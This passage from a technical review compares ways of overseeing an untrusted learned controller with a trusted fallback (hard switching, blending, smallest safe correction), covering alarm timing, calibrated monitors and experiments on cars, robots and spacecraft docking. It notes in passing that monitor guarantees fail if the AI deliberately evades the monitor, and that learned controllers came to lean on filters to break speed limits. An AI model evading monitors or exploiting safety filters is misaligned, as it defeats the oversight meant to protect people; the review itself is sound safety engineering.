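| Equal blend, unchecked | 0 (collision) | +0.3 (collision) | +0.95 (collision) |
| Smallest blend that passes the check | −1.5 (w = 0) | +1 (w = 0.79) | +1 (w = 0.55) |
| Smallest safe correction | −1.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Hard switching | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The proposal at −0.9 would only clip the obstacle. The smallest safe correction moves it by 0.1 metres. Every blend between the proposal and the far side of the obstacle causes a collision, so the checked blend has to move it 1.9 metres across the road, which is hardly gentler than a full handover.

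The check also takes computing time. For a machine with n state variables, an unchecked blend of the drone type integrates n equations at each step, while the smallest sufficient blend of van Wijk and colleagues integrates 3n. Their blend still takes less computing time than the smallest safe correction, and it doesn't need a numerical solver, which certification rules may exclude.

This efficiency depends on the constraints being linear in the weight, which makes the safe weights a single range ending at 1. Around an obstacle, the safe weights can form separate ranges, and the monitor may have to test many weights. The decision module that Jäger and colleagues built for their wheeled robot takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. If each test took as long as that worst case, testing 21 weights from 0 to 1 would take about 87 milliseconds, longer than the robot's 50-millisecond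 control step. A monitor that ran out of time would have to fall back on hard switching.

When a sound check is in place, the reasons for mixing are that it makes commands smoother and averages out random errors. Mixing provides these benefits when the two controllers have chosen the same route and differ only in the details. A system that compares only commands may not detect that they have chosen different routes. Twenty metres before the obstacle, the headings for −1.5 and +1.5 metres differ by less than 9°, and the agreement score in Smith and colleagues' BlenDAgger would be 0.99 out of 1. To tell the routes apart that early, the monitor needs information about which side of the obstacle each controller plans to pass on.

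## What a late or uncertain alarm changes

Checking an action before executing it works only if the monitor raises the alarm in time and is right about the danger. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The fallback would brake at 5 metres per second squared, while the untrusted controller keeps accelerating at 2. With a blending weight of w, the car slows down at a rate of

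5w − 2(1 − w) = 7w − 2

and needs 200/(7w − 2) metres to stop. If w is below 2/7, it does not slow down at all.

| Fallback's weight (w) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Speed at the wall if the alarm comes 40 m away (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none, still accelerating | never stops | 20.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 133 | 16.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 62 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 47 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 0 |

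If the alarm comes 40 metres from the wall, full handover barely stops the car in time, while an equal blend slows it by only about a sixth. A blend therefore has to begin earlier or rise to full handover in time. If w rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one second, the car needs 54 metres to stop. A hard switch delayed by half a second would need about the same distance.

### Earlier alarms are more often false

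Suppose the untrusted controller normally stops at red lights by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it starts braking 100 metres before the line. A fixed equal blend has to begin at 133 metres, when nobody can yet tell whether the controller will stop, so it would intervene at every red light. Full handover can wait until 40 metres. By then, an ordinary stop has slowed the car to about 13 metres per second, and the fallback could stop it in 16 metres, so there is no alarm.

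A blend that reaches full handover within a second falls between the two. It has to begin at 54 metres, when an ordinary stop is already well under way.

The alarm also has to come before the fallback reaches its limit. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the backup controller pushes harder as an angle grows, until the motor can push no harder. The design sets the alarm threshold below the angle where this happens.

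A slow monitor raises late alarms, and some designs treat an alarm after a deadline as no alarm. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) tests robots that have to notice when a partner changes behaviour, and counts any detection after 150 milliseconds as a miss. After a change, detection reduced collisions from 2.34 per episode to between 0.99 and 1.29, preventing only about half of them.

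Delay can itself be the alarm. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking...*, describe a switch that starts a timer in each control cycle and has a conventional controller choose the next action if no observation arrives within a set time. This alarm requires no judgement about whether the AI's action is dangerous, but it catches only dangers caused by delay.

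### How much control to give when the danger is uncertain

Let p be the probability that the untrusted action is dangerous. Executing it in full when it is dangerous causes harm H, and using the fallback in full when there was no danger costs C. If both losses scale linearly with the share of control, the expected loss is

L(w) = p·H·(1 − w) + (1 − p)·C·w.

This is a straight line in w, so its lowest point is always at one end. The best choice is w = 1 when

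p > C/(C + H),

and w = 0 when p is smaller. With H = 1,000 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

| Probability of danger (p) | Loss with w = 0 | Loss with w = 0.5 | Loss with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 10.00 | 5.50 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 100.00 | 50.45 | 0.90 |

An equal blend is never the best option in the table, so uncertainty about the danger is not in itself a reason to blend. At a 1% probability of danger, the blend's expected loss is more than five times that of the fallback.

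The same straight line applies when the machine picks one of the two controllers at random and keeps it. The effects of intermediate actions don't matter here, because the machine never executes one. On average, this random choice cannot beat the better of the two controllers.

Blending is best when the loss grows with the square of the distance from the right action. Suppose the right action is u_T with probability p and u_U otherwise, and that an error of a given size costs the same in either direction. The expected loss is then proportional to

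p·(1 − w)² + (1 − p)·w²,

which is lowest at w = p. When p is 0.5, the equal blend halves the expected loss of either controller alone. Small steering errors on an open road might work like this, since a slight deviation hardly matters and a large one matters a lot.

If the stakes are unequal, the best weight under squared losses becomes

w = p·H / (p·H + (1 − p)·C).

If a disaster is a thousand times worse than a needless intervention (H = 1,000 and C = 1), the best blend gives the fallback a 0.09 share of control when the probability of danger p is 0.01%, 0.5 when p is 0.1% and 0.91 when p is 1%. The fallback therefore has nearly full control even at a 1% probability of danger.

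If intermediate actions are dangerous, as when the two controllers steer round opposite sides of an obstacle, the loss is highest in the middle of the blend, and using one controller alone is again the better choice. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) similarly recommends a hard switch between clearly separate modes, and a blend only when the intermediate mixtures make physical sense and share a set of safe outputs.

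Whether to blend depends on the shape of the loss, which can change with the timing of the alarm. If the alarm comes when the car is 40 metres from the wall, the square of the impact speed is 560(1 − w). If harm is proportional to the energy of the crash, this is exactly the linear case, and the only intervention worth considering is full handover. If the alarm comes at 60 metres, any weight above 0.76 stops the car in time, and further braking has no benefit. The best choice is then either no intervention or a weight of 0.76, the smallest sufficient blend.

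### Learning when to switch

Engineers rarely know p, H and C for every state, so some let the system learn when to switch. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) begins with the faults of two common rules. One rule keeps the untrusted controller running while the next state is safe, so it may switch to the fallback only when a crash is unavoidable. Looking a few steps further ahead does not fix this, because the crash may come just after the last step checked.

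The Simplex rule requires that the fallback be able to recover from the next state, which is safe but can be needlessly cautious. A car halfway through overtaking a lorry might be safe if it finishes but in danger if the fallback brakes. The rule would forbid overtaking even if the untrusted controller always completed it safely.

Miller and colleagues instead reward the system for each step in which the untrusted controller acts, and penalise it for reaching an unsafe state. For a machine with n states, a maximum reward of r per step and a discount factor of γ, which makes later rewards count for less, they set the penalty at

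r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

In a predictable machine, a fixed switching rule either leads to an unsafe state within n steps or never does. The penalty for reaching an unsafe state outweighs all the rewards the system could ever collect, even after n steps of discounting, so the best rule is a safe one if one exists. With γ = 0.995 and n set to 400, as in most of the experiments, the penalty is about 1,500 times the reward for one step.

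The comparison covers the learned rule and one based on reachability, each run in 100 randomised simulations per scenario. The reachability rule computes the states the untrusted controller could lead to and hands control to the trusted fallback if any of them is unsafe. The figures give the share of time the untrusted controller was in control.

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
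| Following a car at a safe distance | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four vehicles in formation | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule led to a failure in these tests. The learned rule used the untrusted controller much more in three scenarios and less in the other two. Miller and colleagues attribute the lower use to training that found a safe rule but not the best one. The learned rule was also faster, taking 6 milliseconds to decide for the formation, while the reachability rule took 876. In 876 milliseconds, the car approaching the wall would travel more than 17 metres.

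The proof applies to the best possible rule, which the trained neural networks only approximate. A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which is far too high if a disaster is a thousand times as bad as a needless handover.

Dynamic Simplex, the driving system of Luo and colleagues, explicitly compares the losses. To decide on a handover, it scores each controller by its normalised expected speed minus its likelihood of collision. The team estimated both quantities from 111,800 simulated drives and weighted them equally. If the AI's speed score were 0.8 and the fallback's 0.5, the system would hand over only when the AI's likelihood of collision was at least 0.3 higher than the fallback's. That threshold allows a lot of risk if a collision would be disastrous. For real vehicles, Luo and colleagues assume that engineers will add verified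 safety conditions that also trigger the handover.

Planning ahead before returning control reduced switching. On four tracks without sensor failures, the system returned control to the AI between 0.7 and 3.0 times per run on average, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 times for a version that looked only one step ahead when switching in either direction.

Gohari and colleagues' algorithm learns while the machine operates. It estimates each controller's performance and safety and picks the one whose worst shortfall on either measure is smaller. If one controller scores 0 for performance and 1 for safety, and the other scores 2 and 0, it picks the second, which falls 1 point short on safety, while the first falls 2 points short on performance. The algorithm guarantees that its choices become nearly as good as an expert's on average over time. Because that average can still include an early disaster,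 the algorithm suits settings where the machine can survive its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues' review of backup-based filters compares ways to choose the switching time without learning. The gatekeeper method simulates the untrusted controller for a time T, followed by the backup, and looks for the longest T that keeps the whole path safe. The untrusted controller stays in charge if any T above zero is safe. In a simulated corridor with a moving obstacle and a side pocket to hide in, gatekeeper left the untrusted controller's action unchanged 87.5% of the time and reached the goal. The figure was 55.3% for a filter that checked only a switch at the next step, and 28.8% for one that made the smallest safe correction. Both of these filters kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal.

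Gatekeeper and the learned rule get more out of the untrusted controller partly by relying on it. Partway along a path that gatekeeper has approved, switching immediately to the backup may be unsafe, so the robot depends on the untrusted controller to behave as it did in simulation. This reliance is reasonable when engineers can run the controller's code in advance. For an AI that might act differently than it did in simulation, the stricter requirement that the fallback be able to recover from the very next state is worth the lost performance.

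### Monitors that report calibrated risk

The threshold C/(C + H) is useful only if the monitor's estimate of risk is accurate. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for correcting such estimates using past cases. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) use it to warn test pilots 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. They simulate flights that end in a violation, record how dangerous the monitor rates each one 0.25 seconds beforehand, and set the alarm so that it would miss at most a chosen fraction of them. For each of ten versions of the monitor, the share of missed warnings in 500 simulated test flights stayed below that fraction.

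With N dangerous examples, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), unless the alarm is always on. Each of the team's datasets has 50 violations, which gives a limit of about 2%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 999 violations, which are easy to collect in a simulator but not from an AI that seldom does anything dangerous.

Engineers can instead calibrate an alarm to limit false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its alarm for robot failures using successful runs only, which limits false alarms but not misses. The false-alarm rate also depends on the period over which it is counted. A monitor that checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks does so about every 17 minutes. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), an alarm designed to be false in 5% of short intervals was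 false in 10% of the longer observation windows, and it detected only 176 of 308 takeovers.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured both kinds of error on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the monitor had to prevent spills. One monitor used only a camera, and the other also had a touch sensor in the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only monitor put the risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The team then calibrated both monitors to miss about 12% of spills:

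| Monitor | Alarm threshold (predicted risk) | Full bottles it let the arm pour | Empty bottles it stopped the arm pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 2% | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 24% | 14% | 40% |

Calibration made the weaker, camera-only monitor as safe as the better one, but also made it block most of the harmless pours, so its alarms carry little information. If half the bottles are full, an alarm from the camera-only monitor raises the probability that the bottle being poured is full from 50% to 51%, compared with 68% for an alarm from the better monitor.

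With H = 1,000 and C = 1, an alarm from the camera-only monitor would change the best decision only if between about 0.10% and 0.13% of pours were dangerous. For the monitor with touch, the range is about 0.05% to 0.43%. If dangerous pours are rarer than a monitor's range, the robot does better to ignore that monitor's alarm, and if they are more common, the fallback should act even without an alarm.

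Some monitors can indicate uncertainty directly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) puts a calibrated error band around each prediction and labels moments as safe or uncertain. When a disaster would be far worse than a needless handover, an "uncertain" label should usually trigger the fallback.

An earlier alarm is safer only if the fallback works wherever it takes over. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) simulated a car overtaking another with oncoming traffic. Each filter combined a learned estimate of safety with a learned fallback. The researchers measured how much each estimate tended to exaggerate safety, subtracted that amount, and switched to the fallback when the result reached zero. The untrusted controller alone crashed or left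 the road in 46% of 50 trials. Across five separately trained filters, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%.

The worst filter had the largest correction, so it switched earliest. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that switching early put its fallback far from the other cars, in situations that were rare in its training. When the system chose the filter with the highest estimate of its own safety at each step, the rate was 4%, close to that of the best single filter.

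All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. That condition can fail if the untrusted AI is retrained or deliberately evades the monitor. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that the safety case should rest on the checking system, not the AI. An error rate measured on one AI's actions does not meet that standard.

### When the monitor misses the danger

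If the monitor raises no alarm, every method that waits for one executes the dangerous action. For example, if the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the untrusted controller keeps accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and no alarm comes, the car hits the wall.

| Arrangement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hard switching | Hits the wall at 23.7 m/s |
| Blending, with the weight set by the monitor | The same, since w stays at 0 |
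| Smallest safe correction | The same, since the action counts as safe |
| Constant blend, w = 0.2 | Hits the wall at 21.2 m/s |
| Random mixture, p = 0.2, drawn once | Stops with probability 0.2, otherwise hits at 23.7 m/s |
| Component-wise mixing, fallback always controls speed | Stops, if the fallback itself detects the wall |

If the monitor detects the danger but underestimates it, the smallest correction that appears safe will be too small. With a hard switch, the size of the error does not matter as long as the alarm still comes in time.

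The constant blend and the random mixture give some protection without an alarm, but they reduce performance all the time. When losses are linear, they are never the best protection. The fallback should have full control if the danger that remains when the monitor has raised no alarm is above the threshold, and no control if it is below. Giving the fallback permanent control of the most dangerous component, such as speed, offers much stronger protection, but only against dangers that controlling that component can prevent.

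The monitor and the fallback sometimes fail together. In another experiment by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. With only a camera, the safety system could not measure the temperature, and it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. The fallback also failed, because it had learned from the same camera-based model as the monitor and had not learned that lifting the pan would help. When the team trained the model to predict infrared images too, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials while still using only the camera, although it often acted earlier than necessary.

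A monitor that keeps checking may detect a danger it missed at first. If the alarm comes after the car has accelerated for another 10 metres, full handover still cuts the impact speed from 23.7 to 11.8 metres per second, while an equal blend cuts it only to 18.7.

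## What direct comparisons found about safety and performance

Engineers often compare a method of combining two controllers only with each controller alone, as Ramakrishna and colleagues did with their weighted Simplex car. A few studies instead compared two or more combination methods on the same task.

Even these comparisons can mislead. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safety methods for learning controllers, using the original code. In some of those studies, the favoured method had easier starting conditions or more careful tuning than its rivals. Once the team accounted for such advantages, almost all of the improvement disappeared.

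### Robots crossing a circle

Sheikhi and colleagues compared hard switching with component-wise mixing on their simulated robots, which must cross a circle without coming too close to one another. The untrusted controller steers them towards their targets on the opposite side, while the fallback pushes them away from the crowded centre. The Black-Box Simplex monitor checks a plan for the whole group every 0.3 seconds.

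With hard switching, a single predicted collision makes the monitor reject the plan for every robot. The whole group then follows the plan stored at the previous step, so even robots with a clear path turn back. This happens more often in larger groups because the number of pairs that might collide grows faster than the number of robots, from 55 pairs among 11 robots to 120 among 16.

With mixing, the monitor tries to rescue most of the new plan:

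1. It checks the new plan for the whole group and accepts it if it is safe.
2. If two robots would collide, it picks one of them and gives that robot its part of the stored plan.
3. It checks the resulting group plan, and if there is still a conflict, it gives another robot its part of the stored plan.
4. If every robot ends up with its stored part, the group follows the stored plan, which the monitor already knows to be safe.

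In what the paper calls "command blending", each robot follows either its part of the new plan or its part of the stored one. No robot executes an average of two commands, so the results are not evidence about averaging. The monitor checks every mix of the two plans before the robots execute it, so the safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex applies unchanged.

Each simulation lasted 200 steps, or one minute. The table gives the average share of robots that reached their targets and their average distance from the targets at the end.

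| Robots | Arrived, switching | Arrived, mixing | Final distance, switching | Final distance, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 8% | 99% | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 0% | 94% | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0% | 88% | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0% | 80% | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0% | 59% | 24.3 | 10.0 |

With 13 or more robots, none reached its target under switching. The group was in something like a *livelock*, a computing term for when a system keeps acting but makes no progress. As the robots approached the centre, the monitor predicted a collision and sent them all outwards. Once they had spread out, the untrusted controller's plan passed the check again and led them back into the same conflict. If the circle had a radius of 10 units, as in the team's other tests, the robots started 20 units from their targets, and switching left groups of 12 or more farther away than that on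 average.

Mixing breaks the cycle because a few robots give way while the others cross, which clears the centre for those that waited. A minimum dwell time probably would not have broken the cycle, because the robots would have retreated for longer but still come back to the same conflict.

The paper reports 20 runs per setting, but the switching results for 11 and 12 robots seem to come from 12 runs each. Their means and standard deviations match 12 runs in which either all the robots arrived or none did. All of them would have arrived in five runs with 11 robots and in one run with 12, which would account for the 8%. With mixing, the figures for 12 robots match 19 runs in which every robot arrived and one in which two did not. The difference between mixing and switching is still far too large to be chance.

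In a separate demonstration, hard switching brought all 12 robots to their targets, although the monitor rejected the untrusted plan ten times. Switching performed much worse in the repeated runs than this single run would suggest.

Mixing takes more computing, because the monitor may have to check up to 16 group plans per step for 16 robots. Sheikhi and colleagues note the extra computing but do not measure it. One check of seven robots took 1.5 milliseconds. At that rate, 16 checks would take 24 milliseconds, well within the 300-millisecond step, though each check would take longer with a larger group.

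Two features of the task favoured mixing. The fallback drove the robots away from their targets, so every needless handover set them back, and a fallback that stopped them instead might have set them back less. The robots also affect one another only by getting in the way, so they are easier to control separately than the steering and speed of a car. Mixing is unsuitable when all the robots have to complete a task together or not at all.

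The same paper compares two ways of using the collision-avoidance networks that serve as its F-16 fallback. In the original system, the networks determine when to override the pilot's route, whereas in Black-Box Simplex they only supply recovery plans. The aircraft had to stay 1,500 feet apart. When four F-16s crossed a circle, they stayed at least 5,342 feet apart under the original system. Under Black-Box Simplex, they came within 1,600 feet of each other but stayed closer to their direct routes. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other under the original system, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. These are single simulations, but they show that changing the rule for intervening can make the same fallback both safer and less disruptive.

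### Four filters for spacecraft docking

Dunlap and colleagues compared hard switching with the smallest safe correction on a simulated spacecraft approaching another. The spacecraft had to stay below 10 metres per second in each direction and obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer:

v ≤ 0.2 + 0.0041·d,

where v is its speed in metres per second and d its distance from the target in metres. The limit is 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre and 0.6 at 100 metres. The main controller, which engineers had designed by hand, ignored both rules.

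The team built each method with two kinds of monitor. An *explicit* monitor uses a formula to check whether the state is in the safe set. An *implicit* monitor simulates the fallback from that state, here for five seconds, and checks whether the spacecraft would stay within the limits.

| Filter | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
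| Explicit correction | 3.25 | Intervened before it reached the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Implicit correction | 13.33 | Looked the same as explicit correction |

All four filters kept the spacecraft safe. The times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter.

The choice of monitor affected computing time more than the choice between switching and correcting. Using a simulation instead of a formula made switching about 11 times slower and correction about four times slower. Correction, which requires solving a quadratic program, was 3.25 times slower than switching with the formula but only 18% slower with the simulation. An engineer who has no formula for the safe set and has to simulate the fallback therefore saves little computing time by switching instead of correcting.

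The chattering is weaker evidence against switching than it seems, because the two switching filters had different fallbacks. The explicit filter's fallback chose the thrust that kept the spacecraft exactly on the limit, which is close to making the smallest possible correction. The implicit filter's fallback steered towards a parking orbit, while the main controller kept heading for the target. With no dwell time, control could pass back and forth between them at every step. A different fallback or a dwell time might have stopped the chattering while still using hard switching.

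Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is scarce. For physical tests and real operations they recommend correction, because correction interferes less with the main controller. Their simulations support the first recommendation better than the second. The simulations started from a single state, and the researchers judged smoothness from plots and did not measure how long docking took or how much fuel it used.

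Computing time can also depend on how often the untrusted controller proposes something unsafe. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that begins each step by simulating its untrusted learned controller some way ahead. If the simulated path is unsafe, the computer searches for any safe way to continue after the proposed action. If it finds none, it searches for a different action. A bad proposal can therefore require three calculations instead of one. The team retrains the learned controller on data from the safety controller's interventions so that it needs fewer of them.

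### Learning with a filter in place

A controller trained while a filter overrides it may learn to behave differently from one trained without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues studied this by training 880 controllers with reinforcement learning on a pendulum task and on two- and three-dimensional versions of the docking task. For each combination of task, filter and training method, they trained ten controllers from different random seeds. They tested every controller 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

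In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Controllers trained with SAC, one of the study's two learning algorithms, rarely docked, so the ranking of filters is based on the other, PPO. The table shows the PPO controllers that received a small penalty for each intervention. "Speeding" is the average number of steps per attempt in which the spacecraft broke a speed limit with the filter off.

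| Filter during training | 2D: docked, filter on | 2D: docked, filter off | 2D: speeding | 3D: docked, filter on | 3D: docked, filter off | 3D: speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 88% | 89% | 1 | 94% | 93% | 1 |
| Explicit correction | 93% | 80% | 153 | 89% | 89% | 6 |
| Implicit switching | 73% | 46% | 148 | 89% | 92% | 1 |
| Implicit correction | 95% | 77% | 156 | 3% | 0% | 78 |

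Explicit switching was the only filter whose controllers hardly ever broke the speed limits in either task once the filter was off. Hamilton and colleagues suggest this is because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, so the controller can explore more freely and learn from a wider range of situations. A correcting filter steers the controller away from the limits earlier, which makes the controller's experience more repetitive.

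The correcting filter began intervening much earlier than the switching filter. Some controllers were trained with a penalty for speeding instead of a filter. In two dimensions, they broke a limit in about one step per attempt. In tests of these controllers with the explicit filters on, the switching filter intervened in about one step per attempt and the correcting filter in 135. A filter that changes each action as little as possible may therefore change many more actions than one that switches.

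Correction made smaller changes than switching but intervened more often. Among the table's two-dimensional controllers trained with implicit filters, correction intervened in 205 steps per attempt with an average change of 0.28, while switching intervened in 108 steps with an average change of 2.06.

The 3% docking rate for implicit correction in three dimensions probably reflects a faulty or badly tuned filter. Controllers trained without a filter docked in 80% of attempts when they flew alone, but in only 3% with this filter, which intervened at every step. The result shows that a correcting filter can fail badly, but not that correction generally works badly in three dimensions.

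Chance also had a large effect. For each of the four filters, the study reports a separate set of controllers trained with the speeding penalty but without a filter. All four sets were trained the same way, yet in two dimensions with the filter off, they docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of attempts. A difference such as 89% against 80% in the table could therefore easily be luck. The difference between one step of speeding and about 150 is much harder to explain by luck.

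Controllers trained without a filter but with the speeding penalty were consistently among the best, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward function is generally more important than a filter during training. A filter is still necessary if the training itself has to be safe, as on a real machine.

### Controllers that depend on the filter

A controller depends on a filter if it needs the filter to behave safely or complete its task. PPO controllers trained in two dimensions with implicit switching and no penalty for interventions docked in 92% of attempts with the filter on and 34% with it off. Those trained with explicit correction instead docked in 96% of attempts with the filter on and 23% with it off.

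The reward probably encouraged this. The controllers earned reward for getting closer to the target, and learning algorithms usually value early rewards more than late ones. A controller could therefore approach fast and leave the braking to the filter. Even with the penalty, each intervention subtracted only 0.001 points, while docking earned 1. The two-dimensional controllers that trained with explicit correction and the penalty relied on the filter in 199 steps per attempt, so they lost about 0.2 points. Their attempts lasted 512 steps on average, compared with 710 for those that trained with explicit switching.

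A controller can depend on the filter even if it docks almost as often without it. In two dimensions, controllers trained with explicit switching and no penalty docked in 85% of attempts with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, they broke a speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. They had learned to slow down in time to dock, but not to obey the limits on the way.

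Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the filter's action in the training data as if the controller had chosen it. This worked badly with PPO, which is designed to learn from actions the controller chose itself. In the pendulum task, the resulting controllers kept the pole within its limits for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for only 65 steps on average without it. Smith and colleagues did get a better policy from blended corrections with BlenDAgger, but their robot was learning to imitate a person, so the corrections were examples to copy.

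Whether it is a problem for a controller to rely on its filter depends partly on whether the filter will always be there. Oh and colleagues recommend training the controller with a filter and keeping the same filter in deployment. Their proof that a perfect filter does not reduce the best long-run performance applies to the controller and filter together and does not require the controller to be safe alone.

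Experiments from 2025 tested this approach on a simulated car with two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to drive quickly round a circle inside a wall. The experiments used two filters, both of which replaced unsafe actions with the fallback's action. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. The other used a learned estimate of safety.

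The filter that simulated the fallback allowed no safety violations in five training runs on each task. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than the two comparison methods that trained without a filter. Controllers with either filter eventually performed at least as well as those without one. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher final reward than the other methods, perhaps because the car wasted less time on dangerous attempts to go faster. Both filters switched to a fallback, so the study compares two monitors and does not show whether blending or correction would have done better.

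A controller that depends on the filter gives the filter more opportunities to fail, which is a reason to penalise interventions even if the filter always stays on. Suppose each intervention has an independent 0.1% chance of failing. A controller that needs one intervention per attempt then has a 0.1% chance of a failure, while one that needs 199 has an 18% chance. These probabilities are invented, and a failed speed correction would not always cause an accident.

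### Replacing an unsafe action or projecting it

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of keeping a learning controller safe. *Replacement* discards an unsafe action and executes a safe one. *Projection* makes the smallest safe correction. *Masking* lets the controller choose only from safe actions. They tested all three on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay near a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each.

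All three methods used the same safe set, so a better monitor does not explain the differences between them. None allowed a safety violation, whereas the unfiltered controllers still had some after training had converged. On the quadrotor, which separated the methods more clearly than the pendulum, replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

This is not straightforward evidence for hard switching, because the replacement in the main comparison was a random choice from all the safe actions, not a trusted fallback. Choosing this way requires knowing the whole set of safe actions, which the Simplex architecture does not require. Krasowski and colleagues also tested replacement with a fixed fallback, which was among the best-performing methods when combined with a penalty for interventions. They cite a study of energy management in which a fixed fallback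 performed better than random safe actions.

A random safe action could be better than the nearest one because it usually lies further inside the safe set. Projection picks the nearest safe action, which lies on the edge of the set, and the team found that this often left few safe actions to choose from at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the safe set could become very small. When the small car enters the bend with safe steering angles from 16° to 30°, projection turns a proposal of 10° into 16° every time, while random replacement averages 23°. Random actions may also help a controller explore during training, but this advantage would disappear once training ended.

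Small numerical errors also sometimes left projection's optimisation problem with no solution, so the system had to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a fallback controller. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that future systems should project actions to a point inside the safe set and learn how large the margin should be. The corrected action would then be further from the proposed one, which loses some of the advantage of making the smallest correction.

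As in the docking study, the ranking depended on how the controller learned from interventions. Without a penalty, projection did much worse than replacement. Adding a constant penalty for each intervention improved both methods, and their average reward then exceeded that of the unfiltered controllers. Recording the corrected action in the training data helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO. The team attributes this difference to replacement changing the action more, which makes the recorded action less like anything the controller would have chosen.

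Both this study and the docking study found advantages in replacing unsafe actions outright, but mainly for controllers that were still learning. For a controller that has finished training and will always run with its filter, the closest evidence is how often the PPO controllers docked with the filter on. By that measure, explicit correction did slightly better than explicit switching in the two-dimensional docking task and slightly worse in the three-dimensional one, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

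### Results for each operation

The table includes results from Ramakrishna, Smith, van Wijk and their colleagues because the four main comparisons did not test averaging. None of these studies ran all three of averaging, hard switching and the smallest safe correction on the same machine with the same monitor, so figures from different studies are not comparable. Random safe replacement does not count as a random mixture because it chooses among safe actions, not between two controllers. "Not measured" marks anything that none of these studies measured.

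| Operation | Safety | Task performance | Computing cost | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switching | No violations in docking (Dunlap and colleagues) | 8% of robots arrived in groups of 12 and none in groups of 16 (Sheikhi and colleagues); best controllers once the filter was off (Hamilton and colleagues) | 1.00 with a formula, 11.31 with simulation (Dunlap and colleagues) | One of two filters chattered (Dunlap and colleagues) |
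| Blending | Left the track less often than the network alone (Ramakrishna and colleagues); not measured against switching | Better training data than full handovers (Smith and colleagues) | 24 equations per step, against 72 for the smallest correction (van Wijk and colleagues) | Jumps 57% smaller than with full handovers (Smith and colleagues); a hand-tuned version oscillated (van Wijk and colleagues) |
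| Smallest safe correction | No violations in docking (Dunlap and colleagues) or quadrotor training (Krasowski and colleagues) | Lower reward than random safe replacement (Krasowski and colleagues); no clear difference from switching with explicit filters on (Hamilton and colleagues) | 3.25 with a formula, 13.33 with simulation (Dunlap and colleagues) | No chattering, judged from plots (Dunlap and colleagues) |
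| Component-wise mixing | Covered by a safety proof, since the monitor checks every mix (Sheikhi and colleagues) | 99% of robots arrived in groups of 12 and 59% in groups of 16 (Sheikhi and colleagues) | Not measured; may need several checks per step | Not measured |
| Random mixture | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

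## What sharing control with people shows

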